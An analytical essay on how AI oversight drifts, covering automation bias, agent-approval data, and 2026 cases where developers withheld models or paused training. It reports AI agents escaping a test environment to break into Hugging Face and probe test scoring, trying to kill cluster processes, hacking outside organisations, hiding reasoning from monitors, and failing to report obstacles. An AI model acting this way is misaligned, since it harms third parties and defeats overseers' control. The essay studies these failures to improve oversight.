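In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes people at NASA who followed the rules and knew about the problem. The warnings were hard to interpret. A flight with little damage often came after a bad one, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat, and others became so frequent that the shuttle seemed to be behaving as predicted. NASA stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget left no room for a full study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle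 appeared to tolerate. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, so each review tended to confirm the last.

NASA rewrote its procedures and replaced managers after the accident. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing. Foam had been breaking off for years. Vaughan worked for the board that investigated, which found that the two accidents had largely the same organisational causes.

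### Work that drifts toward the edge

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained slides of this kind more generally. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured everyday work as moving within a space that has three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond one edge, the workload becomes unbearable beyond another, and an accident may happen beyond the third. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pushes move work toward the third edge. People feel cost and effort every day, but they may not learn where the third edge is until they have crossed it.

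Layers of protection can hide gradual loosening, because breaking one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose three independent safeguards each stop 99 of every 100 dangerous actions, so that only one in a million gets past all three. If staff let two of them decay until each stops only half, one in 400 gets through. With 20 dangerous actions a year, there would still be a 95% chance of a year without an accident to give anyone a reason to check the safeguards.

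Rasmussen's main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. People handling the ship's design, loading, timetable and docking had each made choices that saved time or money, and none of them could see how those choices combined.

Stricter rules may not help much. Rasmussen observed that workers hardly ever follow instructions exactly, and that civil servants can strike by doing so. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while somebody keeps them going. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people adapt and use it up. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the limits of safe operation lie and let them learn to cope near those limits.

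### Where the comparison holds

A developer that confines a useful AI is under the pressures Rasmussen described. Limits take money and effort every day, while the danger they guard against may never appear. Each exception looks like a small step from the one before, and is easier to approve when nothing has gone wrong so far. Safeguards can also weaken one another. Engineers may relax the AI's permissions because they trust the monitoring, while the people who run the monitoring are counting on those permissions to stay strict.

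Drift is more dangerous with AI for two reasons. NASA was at least dealing with the same kind of joint from one flight to the next, whereas a developer replaces its model every few months and may give the new one all the freedom the old one had. Unlike an O-ring, a model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave better.

Other differences favour the developer. Software can record every action an AI takes, which gives its guards much more evidence than NASA got by examining boosters after each flight. A developer can restore most limits within minutes, unless it has published the weights. And an AI's early mistakes are often small enough to survive and learn from.

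Vaughan and Rasmussen also started from disasters and worked backwards. Organisations often drop unnecessary precautions, but people rarely write books about the cases where nothing goes wrong. NASA, for example, quarantined the crews of the first three Moon landings in case they had brought back germs, and ended the practice in 1971 after finding no sign of life. Loosening a precaution is therefore not proof of drift, and is sometimes the correct decision.

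### Advice that becomes an order

An AI can gain control while every limit on it stays in place, if the people who act on its advice stop overruling it. In 1992 Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn discussed APACHE, a computer model that estimated how likely patients in intensive care were to survive. Doctors could treat its estimate as one opinion when deciding whether to continue treatment. Friedman and Kahn imagined that as the model earned a good reputation, staff might begin to act on its recommendations almost automatically. Doctors who disagreed would then find it harder to object, and eventually the model would in effect make the decisions.

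Sotala draws on their argument and adds that people may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check what an AI tells them. He cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on motivation. They pointed out that officials often follow procedure strictly so that nobody can blame them for the result. Following an AI's recommendation would protect them from blame even better.

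Suppose an official expects a penalty of 10 for overruling the AI when it was right, but only 1 for following it when it was wrong, because then everybody blames the AI. Overruling it lowers the official's expected penalty only if the chance that it is wrong is above 10/11, or about 91%. If both mistakes do the public equal harm, the official ought to overrule the AI whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. A careful official will therefore still follow advice that has a 50% to 91% chance of being wrong, despite doubting it.

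Friedman and Kahn were making a forecast, and at first doctors did nearly the opposite. In an American trial called SUPPORT, which reported in 1995, doctors received survival estimates from a model related to APACHE for just over half of 4,804 seriously ill patients. The estimates had no measurable effect on when doctors wrote orders not to resuscitate, or on how long patients spent in intensive care before they died. So experienced professionals don't automatically defer to a good prediction, at least when the decision is about somebody's death and they regard it as theirs to make. Unlike a present-day AI, APACHE also couldn't explain its estimates or answer a doctor's objections.

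### In the loop and on the loop

Soldiers have less time than doctors to disagree with a computer. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only when a person orders it to, while one with a human "on the loop" fires unless a person stops it. Sotala cites Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote in 2012 that the US military wanted the operators of its robot weapons to eventually be on the loop.

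The change matters most when the operator is too busy to act. Suppose a system picks out 20 targets a minute and its operator can examine only five. The system holds its fire on the other 15 if the operator is in the loop, but fires at them without anyone having examined them if the operator is on the loop.

Human approval can also become a formality. According to Sotala, Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that operators of some missile and rocket defences had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Wallach and Allen described robots that point out hidden snipers to soldiers. Once soldiers trust such a robot enough to shoot wherever it points, arming it would only remove the need for a soldier to pull the trigger.

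In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. British investigators noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If a missile had been coming, a crew that stopped to investigate might have died. The need for speed is often a real reason to take people out of a decision, and it will also apply to an AI that defends a computer network.

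### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system and overlook evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in 1999 by having students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted the recommendation.

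Professionals make the same mistake. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

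Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong after a bad suggestion.

Other people trust computers too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed 180 radiologists the predictions of a real AI and found that the radiologists put too little weight on them compared with their own judgement. The predictions didn't make their diagnoses more accurate on average. Earlier experiments found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

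*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment that looked for both tendencies in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew most. The guards of an advanced AI would be in the last group, which is mildly reassuring. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and hadn't spent months watching the AI be right.

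Distrust slows the process that Friedman and Kahn described, but it fades when an AI keeps being right. Checking also starts to look like a waste of time. If an AI makes one mistake in every 1,000 recommendations and each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer has to work for about 167 hours to find one. A manager who sees a month of salary spent on one correction will be tempted to cut the reviews, and the salary spent per correction rises as the AI improves. The reviews are still worth paying for if the rare mistake could be a disaster.

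### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) decide many times a day how much to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how this changed as users gained experience with Claude Code, which at that time still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

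The typical stretch of uninterrupted work stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Trust, habit and more ambitious tasks may all have contributed.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still supervising, and argues that a supervisor needs to be able to step in when it matters, not to approve every action. These users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or because Claude was slow or doing too much, so they were managing the work rather than watching for danger. An interruption may also come after a harmful command has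 run, but Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface were irreversible, so most mistakes could probably still be fixed.

People also supervised harder tasks less, since a long task has more steps than anyone wants to approve one at a time. They had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence that many approvals had become automatic. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. The high approval rate is partly justified because most commands are harmless, but the contrast suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about hundreds of small ones. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance,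 and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Their rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the rate to just 89.6%.

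The testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have read more carefully if mistakes had consequences for them. Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% within a single session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

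### Withheld models at work

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it heavily. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic staff about Claude Mythos Preview. Selected outsiders didn't get the model until April.

In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The figure doesn't separate released models from unreleased ones. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic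 measured.

Withholding a model keeps it from criminals and careless customers, but does much less about an AI that might do harm on its own initiative. Confinement depends on what the AI can reach, however few people know about it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't working for a customer. Inside the company, an agent may work on the developer's own code, its computing clusters and its next model. Anthropic describes one agent that tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. Another tried to put an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. An automated check stopped both agents.

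A model in internal use also has fewer independent people looking for its faults. After a public launch, thousands of researchers and hostile users try to make it misbehave, and some publish what they find. Employees are busy using the model to do their jobs, and those who find a fault may have to keep it confidential.

Anthropic's agents did have limits. Mint reports that a monitor screened every action before it ran and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Another system read the records afterwards and picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reached a person. At this scale people can't approve each action, and they oversee only the cases that automated systems pass on to them. The low numbers may mean that the agents behave well, or that the monitors miss a lot.

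Human review is also under pressure where it survives. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company also uses Claude as a reviewer, and calculated that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. That is a real gain, since those bugs had got past the existing checks, but Claude would still have missed most of them.

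### Trust granted in stages

The obvious reply is that people should give an AI more freedom as it earns trust, as employers do with staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* observes that employees get more open-ended tasks as they gain experience. A developer that never relaxed a limit would never find out which limits it needed. It would also be sensible to start with tasks whose results are easy to check. Engineers preferred to delegate such tasks when Anthropic surveyed its employees in 2025, and most employees said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work.

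NASA's handling of the Moon quarantine and the shuttle O-rings shows how staged trust differs from drift. For the quarantine, NASA knew what it was looking for, exposed animals and plants to lunar material, and then explicitly decided to end it for all later missions. With the O-rings, its main evidence was that no shuttle had been lost. It approved one flight at a time, and nobody ever decided that a joint which regularly burned was good enough for the whole programme. A developer that grants autonomy in stages can say beforehand what evidence would justify the next stage and what would return the AI to the previous one. It also compares the current limits with the original ones and treats a new model as a new case.

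Anthropic's change to Claude Code has features of both. The company measured the effect first and published the figures. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. But it set out to learn whether the check was at least as safe as an average user, who had largely stopped reading the approval requests. NASA also measured each new risk against what its practice had become. The automated check did much better than that low standard, so users are probably safer than they were. That doesn't show whether they are as safe as the original design intended, with an attentive person behind every approval.

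Different people miss different things, but a single automated check that replaces them may miss the same dangerous command in every company that uses it. The safer the check seems, the longer people will leave an agent alone, as Rasmussen would have expected. Anthropic recommends the new default partly because it makes runs of several hours practical.

Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by having X-ray machines sometimes insert the image of a fake weapon into the picture of a real bag. Supervisors count how many each screener misses. A developer could similarly plant harmful actions among its agents' requests, and bad recommendations among its AI's advice, and track what share its staff and monitors catch. If that share fell, it would show that oversight was weakening before an accident did. To act on the warning, the developer would have to slow its agents down even though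 nothing had gone wrong.

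## What happened when developers withheld models or stopped training

If demand, rivalry and habit all push developers towards release, they should seldom hold back a useful AI for long. Since 2019 developers have withheld several models for safety reasons and have sometimes stopped training. The length of these restraints in the public record fits that prediction. The longest that has ended lasted nine months, and most of those in 2026 lasted weeks. But this doesn't prove that pressure ended them, because a developer that fixes a fault in two weeks and carries on leaves much the same record as one that gives in to pressure after two weeks.

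Pauses in training matter because a model in training can already run programs and use tools, so its developer has to confine it long before customers can use it.

The table lists the main cases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research all study AI models from outside the companies that develop them.

| Model or activity | Held back | Went ahead | Length | Outside check |
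|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019: people might mass-produce fake news and spam | 5 November 2019: OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse | 9 months | Academics studied misuse and detection |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026: it could find and exploit serious software flaws | 9 June 2026: Anthropic had added safeguards to a successor, Fable 5 | 9 weeks | AISI tested the behaviour of Mythos 5 |
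| OpenAI's summer training | July 2026: its agents had broken into Hugging Face | August 2026: OpenAI had tightened isolation and monitoring | 2 weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | METR and Redwood studied the breach |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026: OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability | 3 September 2026: OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | 27 days | AISI and Apollo tested the model |
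| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Summer 2026: to improve alignment and security | Internal tests still had no live internet access in October | Several weeks | None known |
| OpenAI's September training | 20 September 2026: a research model had got onto the internet | 1 October 2026: OpenAI had fixed flaws and barred internet access | 11 days | METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes |
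| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026, by press reports: it went beyond its authority in tests | No announced release by early December; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Still withheld | None known |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, to produce fake news, spam and abuse cheaply. It published the remaining three, from smallest to largest, in May, August and November.

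Meanwhile, a team at Cornell found that readers thought fake news from the largest version of GPT-2 was only marginally more credible than fake news from the second largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Withholding the largest version had also become less useful, because two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of it in August.

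Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get publicity. The model turned out to be too weak to do much harm, so withholding it probably prevented little. But OpenAI had also presented the staged release as practice for stronger models. It had no product to sell at the time, so it lost very little revenue by waiting.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic had more to lose when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, mostly ones that make or maintain important programs, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The company did not plan to release that model generally, but hoped to release others of similar ability once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous uses.

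Nine weeks later, in June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The article also reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called the company "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The new model, Claude Fable 5, shared a system card with the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore gave the public much of Mythos's ability with some of the limits, and kept restricting the Mythos models.

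Choosing customers carefully did not change how the models behaved in tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and two of its other models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. AISI separately recorded 19 unauthorised actions, including attempts to create fake identities online. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

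### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

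The agents escaped without anyone at OpenAI deciding to let them out, but people had decided how closely to watch them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using on its public products and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that they would have prevented the breach, so the agents in the laboratory had weaker protection than the models OpenAI was selling.

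### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

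During the pause, OpenAI wrote new rules. Work that runs untrusted code now needs stronger isolation, and one compromised service should no longer be enough to give a model internet access. Automated monitors examine what the models do and pass anything suspicious to more thorough monitors. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

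That last rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on. The night before NASA launched Challenger, that burden fell on the engineers who wanted to stop. The rule will only help if staff pause when the half hour runs out, even when the alarm interrupts an expensive run and the last ten alarms were false.

OpenAI described the cost as great. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). That is a small sum for a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year. The delay to research and the continuing cost of monitoring probably matter more.

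The people in charge also felt pressed for time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" at a briefing on 18 August. He mentioned the need to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI, which could be a reason to strengthen defences as much as to hurry. Forkast reported that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said they were "very far from everything running back to normal." The largest run restarted ten days later.

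### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI held Astra back because of what it might be able to do, although the model had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August the company said publicly that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The framework, first published in 2023, required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily.

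On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating but judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow. It kept the most advanced security abilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI had built a trap from the hardest tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

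OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists outside evaluations of the model's alignment by AISI and Apollo Research. AISI published a less reassuring result on 28 September, when Astra was already on sale. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, Astra had carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both sets of tests examined models without their usual protection, but their results differed on which of the two models keeps to its task. OpenAI's own trap resembled an incident the company had just trained its models to avoid, so AISI's scenario may have been the better test of whether that training had carried over to other situations.

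OpenAI slowed down for a few weeks that summer, although its closest rival, Anthropic, saw no need to. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might therefore release models on different schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's slowdown was the opposite of what happens in the race models, where a developer gives up safety when a rival is close behind.

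### Anthropic's training environments

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are sets of simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives rewards.

If a task has a loophole, a model may score higher by exploiting it than by doing the work, and training then makes that behaviour more likely. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, Anthropic explained in a safety report of 9 October that faulty environments can teach models to work around restrictions in this way. By then, Anthropic had removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

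### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models got limited access to the internet without permission. OpenAI contained the incident, and by 25 September it had paused the training of its most capable models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond what people had asked of them, as the Associated Press reported in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

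OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws that nobody had known about. It fixed these, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It didn't announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not question the decision before it took effect.

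The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had carried out earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

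### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September, the press reported that it had dropped the plan because internal tests had found problems with the model's safety and alignment, including a tendency to act without authorisation, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In a statement on 18 November, OpenAI said it had delayed the release because it needed more time to bring the model up to its internal safety standards, according to Inc. Russia.

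By early December OpenAI had not announced a release of GPT-6.1 Astra and had little reason left to release it. On 17 November it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra at a price 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) treats as the new model's predecessor. Customers therefore got a model that was probably better than the withheld one about seven weeks after the first reports of the cancelled launch.

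OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical ability. It was also the first model OpenAI had released publicly with a High rating for speeding up AI research. OpenAI added stricter safeguards, which also block some legitimate security work. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the 6.2 models more often failed to tell users about obstacles, such as a missing file, in two tests. OpenAI had reduced the problem with extra instructions in its programming tool and was still investigating.

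It's hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra shares the fault that stopped GPT-6.1. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the model often does more than users asked and "seems pretty misaligned" to him. But he also quotes its score of 37.6% on the alignment part of an outside benchmark, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. The model still failed most of that part, and Mowshowitz doubts that such benchmarks measure the right thing.

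AISI confirmed two weeks after the launch that the model's abilities were real. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved the hardest simulated network attack the institute had built, and the newer model took just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that the results were "a floor, not a ceiling." The safety of both releases therefore depends heavily on safeguards that the test left out.

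In August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Grok Build, SpaceX's programming tool, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of use. On 2 December, it agreed to keep supplying models and to include the Astra models. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement contains stronger protections, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Either better protections or a better price would explain why OpenAI changed its mind.

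### Staff warnings in November 2026

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control in internal tests. They said some of the models had hidden their reasoning or produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to the sources, many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely.

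Two dozen sources is a large number for a news story, but they are anonymous, some may not be employees, and "many" is not a measured share of staff at companies that employ thousands. The article also attributes Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to an unreleased research version of Claude, an attribution his own announcement had left open. Inc. Russia points out that nobody outside the companies can yet assess the danger independently, because the companies don't share the details of these models.

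The sources described a debate about three courses of action.

- The companies could stop releasing their most capable models and use them only internally.
- They could sell narrower products for business, science or mathematics that draw on a powerful model without giving customers all of its abilities.
- They could stop training new models. Some insiders thought the problems of control were fixable, while others were unconvinced and favoured this.

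The first course would leave the dangers of internal use, as an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Narrow products would limit customers' access to the model and could still give them most of what they want, but the full model would still be running inside the company. Only the third course would keep a more dangerous model from existing, and it would also cost the companies the most.

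Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several felt that their leaders no longer understood how severe the risks were. Some of the people guarding the models therefore did not trust the people they worked for. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the article includes no executive's response to that specific accusation.

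The companies did reply more generally. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us," and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It had also held back new advanced models from general release that month. Neither spokesperson said what evidence would be enough to go ahead, or who besides the company would have to accept it.

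Some politicians took the warnings at face value. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wanted the public to hear from the employees directly.

Other people are unimpressed by such warnings because they have heard them so often. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) wondered whether calling the next model too amazing to release "still works" as advertising when it happens "with every major release". OpenAI faced the same accusation over GPT-2. The objection has some force, because calling a model dangerously capable also promotes its abilities, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in seeming to be ahead.

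But an advertiser would be unlikely to say that the product deceives its supervisors or that its makers can't control it. Axios reported that some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, though another investor thought the warnings credible. Faisal reports that on the day of the article, Anthropic's shares fell below the price at which the company had first sold them a week earlier. Other news may have caused the fall, but successful publicity would more likely have raised the price. AISI's tests soon confirmed that at least the released models were as capable at hacking as the companies had claimed. A warning can also be both sincere and good for business, so the fact that a company benefits from it doesn't show that it is false.

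### Whether the problem was solved

When a developer ends a pause, it normally says that it has dealt with the danger. This is weak evidence, because it would probably say the same if its investors had lost patience. The length of the pause isn't much better evidence, since some faults take only an afternoon to repair, and a developer can pause for months and then give in to pressure with the fault unrepaired. Three other things are more informative.

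The first is whether the developer published its conditions for going ahead before it saw its results. A developer that sets the standard afterward can choose one it already meets. The standard also has to be specific. "When we are confident" leaves the decision to the developer's judgment, whereas a developer could be seen to break a promise that a model will stay within its task in at least 999 of 1,000 unfamiliar tests.

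Outside verification matters because the developer benefits from concluding that the problem is gone. Outsiders need to check that the new safeguards work, which they don't establish by investigating how an accident happened or measuring how capable a model is.

A developer that gives up sales or months of research by withholding a model or stopping training shows that it took the danger seriously, but not that it removed the danger. Large losses can also reduce safety late in the delay, because each further week gives the people in charge another reason to accept the fix they already have.

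A lack of outside verification can be weak evidence that developers gave in to pressure. As an invented example, suppose somebody at first thinks it equally likely that developers solved a problem or surrendered to pressure. Suppose also that developers obtain outside verification in 40% of the cases where they have solved the problem and 10% of the cases where they haven't. Verification would then raise the chance that the problem was solved from 50% to 80%, but a lack of it would lower the chance only to 40%. This is why most of the cases in the table remain uncertain instead of counting as surrenders.

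When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it set no measurable standard for releasing it, but promised to review its approach after six months. It gave outsiders access, published what they found, and lost little by waiting. Nobody had made the model safe and there was little commercial pressure to release it, so neither explains the eventual release very well. OpenAI had little reason left to wait because the feared harm hadn't appeared and other people could build the same thing.

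When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, it said that general release would require safeguards that blocked the most dangerous uses, but it did not say how well they had to work. It gave up nine weeks of general sales while a limited group of customers used the model. Since Fable 5 came with extra limits and Mythos 5 stayed restricted, the release looks more like a partial solution to misuse than giving in. The incidents with Mythos 5 show that these limits on customers had not solved the separate problem of the models' own behaviour.

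OpenAI's summer pause does worse on the first count, because the company worked out the new security requirements during the pause. The pause was a real sacrifice, and it let METR and Redwood study the breach. But a second model got onto the internet in September, less than a month after the largest run restarted. That is stronger evidence than anything OpenAI wrote in August, and it suggests that the company resumed before it had solved the problem. OpenAI had improved, though, because it contained the September incident itself, whereas in July it traced the attack to its own agents only four days after the victim disclosed it.

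Astra is the best example of restraint that followed a rule. The framework existed before the model and required stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI delayed a valuable product to provide them. Outsiders also tested the model, but OpenAI alone decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and AISI's later result casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authority. The rule seems to have given OpenAI a reason to stop, but it gave less guidance about when to start again.

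Anthropic was right to state its condition for restoring internet access to its internal tests before meeting it. But the condition's value depends on who confirms that the monitoring works, and there is no known outside check. Anthropic also paused its training environments for several weeks, but the length of that pause doesn't favour either explanation.

For the September pause, OpenAI announced a condition that only it could judge, had its own agents test the repairs, and resumed after 11 days. The agents found real flaws, so the company was plainly looking for them. But METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses that OpenAI's checks had missed, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those. Readers who trust OpenAI's engineers can reasonably believe that the company solved the problem, but it has given other readers no reason to believe so.

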